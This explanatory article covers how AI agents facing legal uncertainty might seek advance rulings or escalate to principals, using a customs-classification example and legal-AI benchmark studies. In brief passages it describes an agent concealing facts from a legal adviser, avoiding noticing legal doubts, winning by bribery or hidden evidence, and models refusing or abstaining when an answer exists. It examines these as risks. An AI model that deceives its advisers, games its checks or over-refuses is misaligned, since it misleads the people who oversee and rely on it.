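# Advance rulings, no-action letters and escalation routes for AI agents facing legal uncertainty

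## Legal uncertainty and who can settle it

People and firms often cannot tell from statutes and cases whether a planned action is lawful, or how much tax they will owe on it. Many legal systems let them ask before they act. A tax authority may issue an advance ruling, a regulator's staff may write a no-action letter, a court may declare the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay, and a lawyer will give an opinion for a fee. AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with limited supervision) will face the same questions whenever they do commercial work for a principal, the person or organisation they act for.

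A hypothetical importer uses an AI agent to file its customs paperwork. Tomorrow the factory ships a new device, a desk lamp with a built-in sensor that measures the air in the room and sends the readings to a phone. The official tariff schedule sorts goods into numbered headings and sets a duty for each. The device fits two headings, one for lamps and one for measuring instruments. Suppose lamps carry a duty of 5 per cent and instruments carry none. The agent has to enter one heading on the form, and on a consignment worth $500,000, that choice decides whether the importer owes $25,000.

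The agent may lack a fact, such as whether the sensor works when the lamp is off, which the manufacturer can supply. Or it may have the facts but not know the law, because it never searched the database that holds the customs authority's ruling last year on a near-identical lamp. More research resolves that. But the agent may also have read everything relevant and found that the texts support both tariff headings and that nobody with authority has chosen between them.

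The missed ruling and the open question both leave the agent in legal uncertainty, meaning that it does not know how the law applies to the planned act, whether or not a settled answer exists. Only the open question is a case of legal indeterminacy, in which the legal sources support more than one answer and no one has authoritatively chosen between them. An agent that mistakes an open question for a missed ruling will keep searching for a document that does not exist. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will ask the authority a question that the authority has already answered in print.

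### Open texture, and whether a right answer exists

Even well-drafted rules leave questions open. The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that the difference between teaching by example and teaching by general rule is much smaller than it looks. He imagines a father teaching his son to behave in church. If the father simply takes off his own hat, the boy has to guess which details matter, such as the hand used, the speed, or where the hat goes afterwards. If the father says that every man and boy must take off his hat, the boy can apply the rule by himself in most cases. But Hart argues that at the edge of this rule, as of every general rule, the boy is again left "choosing at his peril or seeking further authoritative guidance".

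Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share some features of a car but lack others, so there are reasons for and against calling them vehicles, and no convention dictates the answer. Whoever resolves the doubt has to decide whether the new case is similar enough to the plain one in relevant respects. That decision is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture and traces it to two limits of human lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are incomplete as a result. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet, and never thought of electric toy cars, has not yet decided how much quiet to give up for a child who wants to drive one.

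Hart argues that rules of interpretation do not remove the difficulty, because they use general terms that themselves need interpreting. If the tariff required importers to classify a composite article by the part that gives it its essential character, that would settle the classification of many articles. For the lamp with the sensor, though, it would still be doubtful which part that is.

Hart did not think better drafting should eliminate open texture, because fixing a word's meaning in advance means deciding future cases blindly. He wrote that legal systems compromise between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and issues left for an informed official to settle when a concrete case arises. He described two ways of doing this. A legislature may set a vague standard, such as a "fair rate", and withhold sanctions until an administrative body has determined what the standard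 requires of a given industry. Or it may require reasonable care, in which case people must comply first and may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they fell short. The first arrangement would suit the import agent much better, and the channels for asking in advance are attempts to provide something like it.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller disputed even Hart's plain cases. He imagined a truck "in perfect working order" that serves as a war memorial in the park. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller largely accepted the idea of a doubtful fringe. But he denied that language alone could fix the core, because nobody could know whether the rule covered the truck without consulting the rule's purpose. If Fuller was right, an agent cannot show that a case is easy just by matching the words of a heading to a product's description.

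Ronald Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. The community is split on whether that is sacrilege, and few of the legislators had thought about it. Dworkin defended what he called the unpopular view, that the question of whether Tom's contract is valid may well have a right answer. He calls validity a dispositive concept, meaning that judges have at least a prima facie duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty not to enforce one that is not valid. Lawyers talk as though one duty or the other must apply, and controversy does not prove them wrong. People still argue about whether Richard III murdered the princes, but it does not follow that there is no fact of the matter.

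Dworkin considered two ways to deny this. The first says that a third category lies between valid and invalid, an "inchoate" contract which the judge may enforce or not. He replied that lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain negation of "valid". A judge may have a duty to enforce, a duty to refuse, or a discretion, but Dworkin thought it a fallacy to infer that contracts must also come in three kinds. The second posits no third category but holds that sometimes neither "the contract is valid" nor "the contract is not valid" is true, just as it would be a mistake to say of a man exactly on the border of middle age either that he is middle-aged or that he is not. Dworkin rejected the arguments for this version from vagueness and from controversy, and added that even if some cases have no right answer, they are very rare in a mature legal system.

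Whether Hart or Dworkin is right, the import agent has to decide tonight whether to file under one heading, hold the shipment, or refer the question to someone with the authority to settle it. If Hart is right about the lamp, somebody has to choose a heading, and the agent's choice doesn't bind any official. If Dworkin is right, one heading is correct, though he grants that the right answer may be uncertain and controversial. Even if the agent has found it, a customs officer who reads the tariff differently will still bill the importer.

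### Whose answer counts

An answer is authoritative when it comes from someone with legal power to give it. Its value to the person who asked depends on whom it binds and whether a court can override it. A private lawyer's opinion on the lamp binds nobody, however good it is. A ruling from the customs authority usually binds the authority, though a court might later read the tariff differently. A court's judgment binds the parties, subject to appeal, and where courts follow precedent it also influences later importers' cases.

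Some legal interpretations also bind only one institution. In the United States, according to *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review* by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. The president usually delegates this job to the attorney general, who passes it on to an office in the Department of Justice. Many of the questions that office handles are unlikely ever to reach a court. *Law-Following AI* also warns that if every AI agent in the country obeyed the latest reading of a statute by any single trial judge, one judge's idiosyncrasy could change the conduct of all of them at once. It suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges should hear such disputes first.

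The main places to take a question are these:

- The organisation's own counsel or a responsible manager can decide what the organisation will do, without binding any official.
- An advance ruling is an authority's written statement, usually binding on it, of how the law applies to a described future transaction.
- A no-action letter is a statement by a regulator's staff that they will not recommend enforcement if the requester acts as described.
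- An advisory opinion is an agency's written view on a described arrangement, binding or not according to the statute behind it.
- A declaratory judgment is a court's binding statement of the parties' rights, without an order to pay or to act.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under agreed conditions and, often, relaxed enforcement.

Escalation means passing a decision, with the facts it needs, along one of these routes to someone with authority to make it. An accountable decision-maker is a named person or body that has this authority and must answer for the result. Reliance means acting on an official answer and so gaining whatever legal protection it carries. That protection lasts only as long as the material facts, those on which the answer rests, remain the same. For example, a ruling on the lamp without its sensor would not protect the importer.

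The principal, not the agent, ordinarily makes the request. AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with duties of their own, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on building AI systems around legal rules and methods. The importer makes the declaration, owes the duty and has the standing to ask. The agent's job is to notice the question, assemble the facts and tell the importer. This fits existing law on human agents, who can sometimes be obliged to ask the principal for clarification, as Kolt and colleagues observe.

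Liability also falls mostly on the principal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, accepts that when an agent's illegal behaviour causes harm, the injured party will in many cases be able to sue the principal in tort. Tort suits work less well in some cases. Immunity doctrines shelter governments, and it may be unjust to blame a principal fully when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors" that bear duties without holding rights. Some workshop participants objected that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought it did not go far enough, because nobody can fairly judge whether an agent broke a duty without giving it some procedural rights, such as counsel or an appeal. Neither objection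 changes the importer's position today, since the importer is still responsible for the legal question and for any money owed.

### The agent that asks a Counselor

The idea of an AI agent that stops to take legal advice goes back at least to a short essay by Cullen O'Keefe. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, starts from the observation that an agent can do exactly what its principal wants and still break the law. He proposed law-following AI, systems that developers design to comply with a defined set of laws whether or not the principal wants them to. Such a system need not carry all the law in its memory. It has to recognise when it faces "sufficient legal uncertainty" and then consult a legal expert, whom O'Keefe calls the Counselor. His sketch runs through these steps for an action that would benefit the principal:

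1. If the action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it.
2. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives the Counselor all the relevant information in an unbiased way, obtains an opinion on the expected legal consequences, weighs those consequences against the benefit to the principal, and decides.
3. Otherwise the agent goes ahead.

The Counselor may be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expected an at least partly automated one to be more robust and efficient in the long run. It could even be a function inside the agent. Its advice should describe the outcome of an idealised legal dispute in which everyone knew the relevant facts, so that an agent gains nothing by planning to conceal them. O'Keefe wanted the agent to give legal risk heavy weight, but not simply to minimise lawbreaking, which would make it too cautious to be useful. In an exchange under the essay, he added that the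 absence of public deliberation about similar actions would itself suggest uncertainty, and that substantial uncertainty might be reason enough not to act.

O'Keefe also identified ways the design could fail. An agent seeking a favourable opinion has a reason to hide what it knows or intends from the Counselor, and getting an honest account of what an AI system knows is an unsolved research problem. Also, if consulting is a nuisance and an agent does it only when it notices a legal doubt, training might reward it for not noticing. O'Keefe listed this risk of encouraging ignorance of the law among the open problems.

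In the lamp example, O'Keefe's 2022 design gives the agent good advice but contains no step at which anyone with authority chooses between the headings. The Counselor might report that the lamp heading is more likely to be correct and that a wrong declaration carries some risk of a penalty. The agent would weigh that and file. O'Keefe chose this deliberately. Since a definitive ruling on legality may require a court case, and court cases are costly, he suspected that an agent should consult the Counselor and then act on its best estimate of the outcome rather than wait for a ruling.

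The Fordham article develops the proposal at length and makes its strongest case for agents that exercise government power. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that, in hard cases, an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. The agent might also conclude that the law is indeterminate. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human source of authority, though they admit that prediction has limits too.

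They also state the most obvious objection to consulting anyone. An agent that had to ask a human lawyer every time it met a legal question would lose much of the speed that makes it useful, and if that loss were large and unavoidable, the proposal would be "much less attractive". The passage appears again in Lawfare's 2026 proceedings. The objection applies strongly to the import agent, because an importer with thousands of product lines cannot send each one to a lawyer.

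O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the consultation will itself be automated: they expect that by the time fully capable agents are in wide use, AI systems will give high-quality legal advice at machine speed, with human lawyers consulted only in some situations. Their evidence was mixed when they wrote. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Later results favour their prediction. The workshop's proceedings put GPT-5 almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, and report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned nothing above a B in 2022.

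That reply works for the missed ruling, which a fast and competent researcher will find, but it helps much less with the open question. A better Counselor can tell the agent sooner and more reliably that both headings are defensible, but it has no more power than the agent to choose one for the customs authority. Part of the case for tying AI agents to law rather than moral principles was that the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues argued, "contains established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes" over what it means. If an agent always acts on its best estimate, those processes go unused until somebody sues.

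## Recognising a question the agent should not settle alone

Judges have long faced a version of the import agent's problem. They often apply law that another court has final authority to interpret, and they have to decide whether the answer is clear enough to proceed without asking that court. Some courts in the European Union have a duty to ask, while federal courts in the United States can choose whether to. Under both arrangements, judges have found ways to avoid asking and have sometimes asked too often, and an AI agent could do either.

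### The duty to refer in European Union law

A preliminary reference is a question about EU law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg during a case. The national court waits for the answer and then decides the dispute itself. Under the EU treaties, any national court may refer a question, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so.

Italian wool importers tested how far that duty goes. They argued that an EU regulation on animal products forbade the fees they had paid Italy's health ministry for inspecting their wool. The ministry replied that the regulation so obviously excluded wool that there was no question to refer to the Court of Justice. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court held that a final court may decide a question of EU law alone if the answer could not affect the outcome of the case, if the Court of Justice has already dealt with the point,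 or if the correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

The exception for obvious answers causes trouble, and the Court attached conditions to it. Before relying on it, a judge must be convinced that the courts of the other member states and the Court of Justice would find the matter equally obvious. The judge must also consider that every language version of an EU law is equally authentic, and that a term may mean something different in EU law than in national law. There were seven official languages in 1982 and there are now 24. Nils Wahl, an advocate general (one of the Court's legal advisers), wrote in 2015 that on a strict reading a judge would almost never meet a truly clear case.

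The Court restated the test in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a dispute over the price of a contract for cleaning Italian railway stations. Another advocate general, Michal Bobek, had advised it to stop asking judges to imagine what other judges would find obvious. He wanted a duty to refer whenever a general question of EU law reasonably allowed more than one interpretation and existing case law did not settle it. The Court kept its three exceptions but made them easier to apply:

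- A judge need not compare every language version, but must take account of differences between versions that he or she knows about.
- The bare possibility of another reading does not create a reasonable doubt if the judge finds none of the alternatives plausible enough, given the provision's context and purpose.
- A judge who knows that other courts have read the provision in conflicting ways must be especially careful before calling it clear.
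- A final court that does not refer must give reasons showing which exception it relied on.

The easiest way to evade the duty to refer a question is to declare a doubtful answer obvious. In 2018 the Court of Justice found that France had breached the treaty because its highest administrative court had decided a question about the taxation of dividends without referring it. The French judges had declined to follow an earlier Court of Justice ruling because it concerned the British tax system, which was different. The Court of Justice held that they could not have been sure it would agree with that reasoning. An import agent could make the same mistake by dismissing last year's ruling on a similar lamp because that lamp had a different base.

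The procedure is also easy to overuse, because a reference usually takes more than a year, which suits a party that wants delay. In *Consorzio*, the Italian court had already made one reference and received an answer when the companies pressed it to refer further questions. The Court of Justice held that the judge, not the parties, decides whether to refer.

An importer can get a question to the EU courts in Luxembourg only if it is already in litigation before a national court that is willing or obliged to refer it. Since October 2024, the General Court, a lower EU court, has handled most references about tariff headings. The test is still useful to an agent that will never take part in a court case, because it makes the agent look beyond its own reasoning. For example, an agent may find the lamp heading obvious but still have to acknowledge that customs offices in two countries have classified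 such devices differently.

### Certification and the *Erie* guess

In the United States, state courts have final authority over state law, but federal courts often apply it. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a federal court hearing a dispute between citizens of different states must follow state law, including the decisions of the state's highest court. If that court has never decided the point, the federal court can certify the question, which means sending it to the state's highest court and waiting for a reply. It can also make an *Erie* guess, which is a prediction of how the state court would rule.

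Nearly every state accepts certified questions. Under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, the answer must be capable of deciding an issue in the pending case, and no state statute, constitutional provision or appellate decision may already settle that issue. Federal appeals courts also weigh other considerations. In *Barenboim v. Starbucks* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers New York faced the question of whether shift supervisors could share tips left for baristas. It certified the question after considering whether New York decisions allowed it to predict the answer, whether the question mattered to the state and might call for value judgments or policy choices, and whether the answer would determine a claim.

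The Supreme Court has occasionally corrected a federal court for guessing at state law. In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer had sued the organiser of a protest in Louisiana after an unknown person threw a hard object at the officer. The federal appeals court guessed that Louisiana law would allow the claim. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and held that the judges should have asked Louisiana's highest court first, because the question was novel and full of value judgments, and the answer might remove the need to decide a difficult free-speech issue. It also repeated that federal courts don't have to refer a question to a state's highest court just because the state's law is unsettled.

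Under *CILFIT*, a European judge looks mainly at how much doubt there is, but a judge in New York also considers whether the answer involves a policy choice that belongs to somebody else. For the import agent, this second consideration matters as much as the first. If tariff officials have not decided how to treat household goods with sensors in them, the first ruling on the lamp will also affect thermostats and mirrors, and a software agent is a poor choice to set that policy, even unintentionally.

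A judge making an *Erie* guess looks at decisions of the state's lower courts, what its highest court has said in related cases, treatises, and how other states have handled the point. The guess decides the case but does not bind the state courts. If the state's highest court later disagrees, the party that lost on the guess usually recovers nothing.

Because certification is discretionary, a judge who doesn't want to wait can always describe state law as clear enough to predict. A judge can also certify a question unnecessarily, when careful reading would have answered it. A party that chose federal court and lost there may ask for certification as a second chance, but appeals courts tend to refuse these requests. State courts can decline to answer the questions they receive.

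### Acting on a prediction of the court's ruling

Instead of asking, an agent could make something like an *Erie* guess every time. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than letting the agent follow its own view of the law. They point out that courts settle legal disputes even where the law is controversial or indeterminate, and that most people in American legal culture accept that a court's reading deserves special weight even from those it does not formally bind.

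O'Keefe and colleagues cite the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting something. Many philosophers reject this as an account of what law is, but O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a person facing legal uncertainty may still be justified in using it as a guide to action. They also worry that it may be hard to distinguish an agent that makes a good-faith effort to follow the law from one that merely rationalises what it wanted to do. Prediction has a practical merit here, because people can at least score a forecast of court decisions against later judgments.

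They also acknowledge that some legal rules will probably never come before a court in a form that a judge can decide, which leaves the agent with nothing to predict. Their examples concern the executive branch of government, but small commercial questions raise a milder version of the problem. Few importers would go to court over $25,000, so in practice the customs officer who sees the form may decide how the rule applies to the lamp.

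A second difficulty is that the agent might be able to influence the result. It could predict a win because it had bribed a judge, hidden evidence, lied under oath or persuaded the president to issue a pardon. None of these bears on whether the act is lawful, so the agent must not count them. O'Keefe and colleagues use the *Erie* guess as a model, since a federal court predicting a state ruling would clearly act improperly if it based its prediction on the swing justice taking bribes. The import agent would likewise have to ignore the chance that customs never opens the box.

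Genuine indeterminacy is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that a court would choose the lamp heading. That estimate is a prediction of how judges would probably rule, and it does not make the lamp heading the law. If the agent simply follows the likelier reading, it files the same form at 60 per cent as at 99 per cent, and the importer never learns how uncertain the classification was. A federal judge who makes an *Erie* guess has the power to decide the case and has usually heard lawyers argue both sides, but the agent has neither advantage. If every importer's agent acted on the same forecast, the dispute that would have brought the question before a court might never arise.

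Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that an importer cannot refer every small doubt. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves ask when an agent may take an action that it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. The prediction is therefore useful, and how much doubt should trigger a question depends on how burdensome it is to ask and how much harm a mistake would do. But an agent can apply such a threshold only if it notices the doubt.

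### Whether language models notice missing facts

Before interpreting the law, the agent has to notice whether a fact or a ruling is missing. Researchers have tested language models on both, and the models often fail.

The most direct evidence on missing facts comes from unemployment insurance. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department and used its internal training materials to write 250 questions about whether a claimant qualified for benefits or about the rules themselves. In 56 per cent of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for the decision, so the correct response was "inconclusive". They gave four commercial systems the relevant statutes and official guidance along with each question.

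The systems were right on 84 to 90 per cent of complete cases, but on average they were right on only 15 per cent of cases that lacked the facts needed for a decision. GPT-5.2 did best on these at 30 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM each scored 8 per cent. The systems did worse when one fact was missing than when four were. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

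These baseline figures probably exaggerate the weakness, because the prompt told the systems to give a clear determination. When Afane and colleagues told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the incomplete cases rose from 30 to 90 per cent. But it became too cautious on complete cases, where its accuracy fell from 85 to 68 per cent. On incomplete cases, Gemini 3 improved from 15 to 65 per cent, with only a small loss on complete ones, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 44 per cent.

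The researchers then built a staged procedure called SPEC. One model instance extracts from the guidance a checklist of everything the decision requires. Another compares each item with the stated facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. A third reviews the result and can overrule it. The system decides only if no critical item remains open, and otherwise reports which facts are missing. SPEC was 89 per cent accurate on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the comparison and review stages, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 70 per cent, so SPEC's accuracy on these cases seems to depend heavily on a separate review.

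The test suits the method because the researchers created the gaps by removing facts, and SPEC uses a checklist drawn from the official guidance to find missing facts. They acknowledge that real files also contain ambiguous statements and facts whose relevance is disputed. They also distinguish their problem from ambiguity about what a rule means. With a checklist, the import agent would know to ask the manufacturer whether the sensor works when the lamp is off. Even after the manufacturer had replied and every item was complete, the choice between the headings could still be open.

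### Whether they notice missing authority

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests what models do when the right ruling is missing. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 test items taken from American court opinions. Each item is a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what it decided) blanked out. The model picks the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits, and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

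Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in many of the items where none was right, from 38 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Demir also tested four "decision models", a new type of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 per cent of such items, but it answered "none" in 26 per cent of the items that did contain the right holding. The ordinary models did that less than 8 per cent of the time.

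Most of these are small, cheap models, and Demir ran the ones that can reason at their lowest setting with reasoning on, so a top model with more time to reason might do better. This error is still the one to guard against in an import agent. An agent that searches the customs rulings for its lamp will always find something that looks similar, and it has to be willing to conclude that nothing it found decides the case.

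### Ambiguous rules and changed wording

If the facts are complete and no ruling exists, the remaining uncertainty is about what the rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure ambiguity by checking whether reasonable interpreters disagree. Five open-source language models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules were instructions for an AI system, not statutes, and were adapted from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

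He and colleagues turned the judges' votes into a score, the Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. When five judges agree, D is 0. With logarithms to base 2, a 4–1 split gives about 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. A high average D over many scenarios suggests the rule, or the range of acceptable ways to read it, needs tightening.

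For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the tested scenarios. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of scenarios. He and colleagues then ran the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations and told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, taken from a set of twelve modelled on those that courts use. This generally reduced disagreement, though the effect varied with the rule and the method.

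He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules, and used a single judge model to read each rule in twelve different ways. When the rewriting model changed "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the rule's average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. They warn that consistent verdicts do not guarantee that a rule still means what its maker intended. An AI company may rewrite its own rules, but an import agent cannot rewrite the tariff, so paraphrasing the two headings until all its models agree would only change the question the models are answering.

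The wording of a question affects a model's answer even when the legal rule stays the same. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 on 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver with cover for car accessories claims for a damaged GPS unit. Each model saw each scenario in nine forms, which swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", added a negation, asked whether the model agreed with a statement, or reversed the order of two options. A competent reader would reach the same view of the GPS claim in all nine forms.

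Purushothama and colleagues report that the models often answered inconsistently, and that slight changes of format could produce wildly different conclusions. The models' judgments correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 American English speakers given the same scenarios, and for some models only under some forms of the question. The study concerns the ordinary meaning of words, on which American judges place much weight, and it doesn't measure how well a model would handle a tariff with official notes. Its models are also well behind the current ones, but anyone can run the same check cheaply on a new model. The researchers point out that the check matters in a dispute because a party with a stake in the answer could choose the wording that produces the one it wants.

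Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeated identically worded questions. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one and condensed each into five paragraphs, with the names changed and both sides' best arguments included. They put every question to three models 20 times, using the settings that should make the output most repeatable. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who compared conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because they gave the arguments different weight.

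These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The experiment's design is still instructive because each of the 500 questions had divided a panel of experienced judges. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 on almost 90% of them. An agent that took consistency as proof that a question had a clear answer would have missed the doubt in all of those cases.

### What confidence and disagreement can show

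An agent's designer can collect three signals of doubt without consulting anyone: the model's stated confidence, how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question many times, and how much different models disagree on that question. These signals measure different things, although people tend to treat them as measures of the same thing.

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that stated confidence is often too high, and that developers should test any such number before treating it as a probability. Stated confidence may also differ from whatever drives the model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence separately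 from its stated confidence and found that the estimate was a far better predictor than question difficulty of when the model would decline to answer. The paper treated stated confidence as a second, only partly independent measure.

Agents add a further problem because they work in many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The paper also shows that an agent can be well calibrated at each step but not about the whole task. If the import agent were right 95 per cent of the time at each of ten independent steps, it would get the entire declaration right only about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, so that calculation is itself unreliable.

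Good calibration would not solve the problem either. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.504 to 0.025. It still picked a holding in 31 per cent of the items where no holding was correct. And on a truly open question, there may not yet be a right answer for a confidence of 0.9 to refer to, unless the number is a forecast of what some court or official will do.

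Repeated sampling shows how much one model's answers vary. A 14 to 6 split on the lamp means this model is near a tipping point on this wording. The arguments may really be balanced, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also mention another possible cause, tiny arithmetical differences between the servers that run the model. The three models they tested were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, about twice as many as expected by chance. Most of the variation therefore came from the particular model and not from the law.

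Disagreement between models shows how far the answer depends on which model the agent uses, and it can expose a mistake that a single model makes every time. Demir found that wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items when a system accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed. However, the system also sent 12.7 per cent of items to a person even though the correct holding was present, compared with 3 per cent for Gemini alone. For most pairs of models, reducing wrong citations to about 2 per cent meant sending more than half of the items for review.

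Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train them on similar texts in similar ways. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that their three models agreed with one another 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but agreed with the court only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. They suggest shared training and bias in the five-paragraph summaries as possible explanations. He and colleagues found that all five of their judge models leaned towards broad readings of rules. That shared leaning alone might lead five such models to call the lamp a measuring instrument.

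These signals are reasons for the agent to look at a question again, but none of them can prove that it is legally indeterminate. Models can disagree because a fact is missing, one of them misread a footnote, or the question was badly phrased, and they can agree on a question that would divide a court. Only the legal sources can show whether a question is indeterminate, so the agent has to read them.

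### A checklist for the import agent

The courts' tests and the experiments suggest a sequence of steps for the lamp with the air sensor. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but not the whole sequence.

1. Check whether the answer matters. If both headings carried the same duty and the same import conditions, the agent could pick the better one and move on. Here the choice is worth $25,000, so it continues.

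2. List the facts on which each heading depends, and mark each as known or unknown without guessing. The agent doesn't know whether the sensor works when the lamp is off. It asks the manufacturer and goes no further until it has a reply.

3. Search for an answer that already exists, in the tariff's official notes, the customs authority's published rulings and the court decisions. "None of these" must be an allowed result. If last year's ruling covers a lamp with the same relevant features, the agent follows it. If the agent wants to set that ruling aside, it must name the difference and explain why customs would accept that the difference matters.

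4. Write the best case for each heading from the tariff's text and purpose. A reading that is merely conceivable does not count. If the case for "measuring instrument" collapses once the agent reads the notes to that heading, there is no open question.

5. Look for signs that others would disagree. Conflicting rulings from different customs offices are strong evidence. The agent should also put the question to itself several times, with the headings in reverse order and in different words, and then to a model from another developer. If the answer flips, it returns to the facts and the search to find out why.

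6. Predict what the customs authority would decide, and then what a court would decide on appeal. The agent leaves out the odds that nobody inspects the shipment. It records the forecast as a forecast, for example 60 per cent for the lamp heading.

7. If only one plausible reading is left, file under it and record the ground, such as an existing ruling or a text that leaves no reasonable doubt. If both headings are still plausible and no authority has chosen between them, the agent treats the question as open. It tells the importer before filing, and hands over the facts, the searches it ran, the case for each heading and its forecast.

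## Weighing the cost of asking against acting or holding back

Once the import agent has reported that both headings are plausible, the importer has three options. It can act, by filing under one heading and accepting the risk. It can hold back, by storing the shipment or cancelling the order. Or it can ask a lawyer or the customs authority and file when the answer arrives. The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is by expected cost, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

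### The import example in figures

This example uses invented figures. The next consignment of sensor lamps is worth $240,000. The duty is $12,000 under the lamp heading, at 5 per cent, and nothing under the instrument heading. If the importer files under the instrument heading and the lamp heading is right, it pays the $12,000 it owed anyway plus a $24,000 penalty. If it makes the opposite mistake, it overpays $12,000 and, for now, cannot reclaim it. Asking costs $1,150, which covers the fee, the paperwork and a few days' storage. We assume for the moment that the answer is always right and that customs finds every wrong declaration.

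Let p be the probability that the lamp heading is right. Leaving out duty that the importer owes in any case, the expected costs are:

- file as an instrument: 24,000 × p
- file as a lamp: 12,000 × (1 − p)
- ask: 1,150

The manufacturer has now confirmed that the sensor works when the lamp is off, and the agent has lowered its forecast for the lamp heading from 60 to 40 per cent. Filing as an instrument therefore costs $9,600 in expectation, filing as a lamp costs $7,200, and asking costs $1,150. If the importer could not ask, it should file under the lamp heading even though that heading is probably wrong, because the penalty is twice the duty it might overpay.

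| Chance that the lamp heading is right | File as instrument | File as lamp | Ask | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $720 | $11,640 | $1,150 | File as instrument |
| 40% | $9,600 | $7,200 | $1,150 | Ask |
| 95% | $22,800 | $600 | $1,150 | File as lamp |

Asking is the cheapest option when p is between about 4.8 per cent (1,150 ÷ 24,000) and 90.4 per cent (1 − 1,150 ÷ 12,000). The range is wide because a question costs much less than either mistake.

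Holding back is a poor choice here. If cancelling the order would lose $10,000 of profit, it is never the best option, because the better of the two filings has an expected cost of at most $8,000, which occurs when p is one third. Storing the goods helps only if the importer learns something while it waits.

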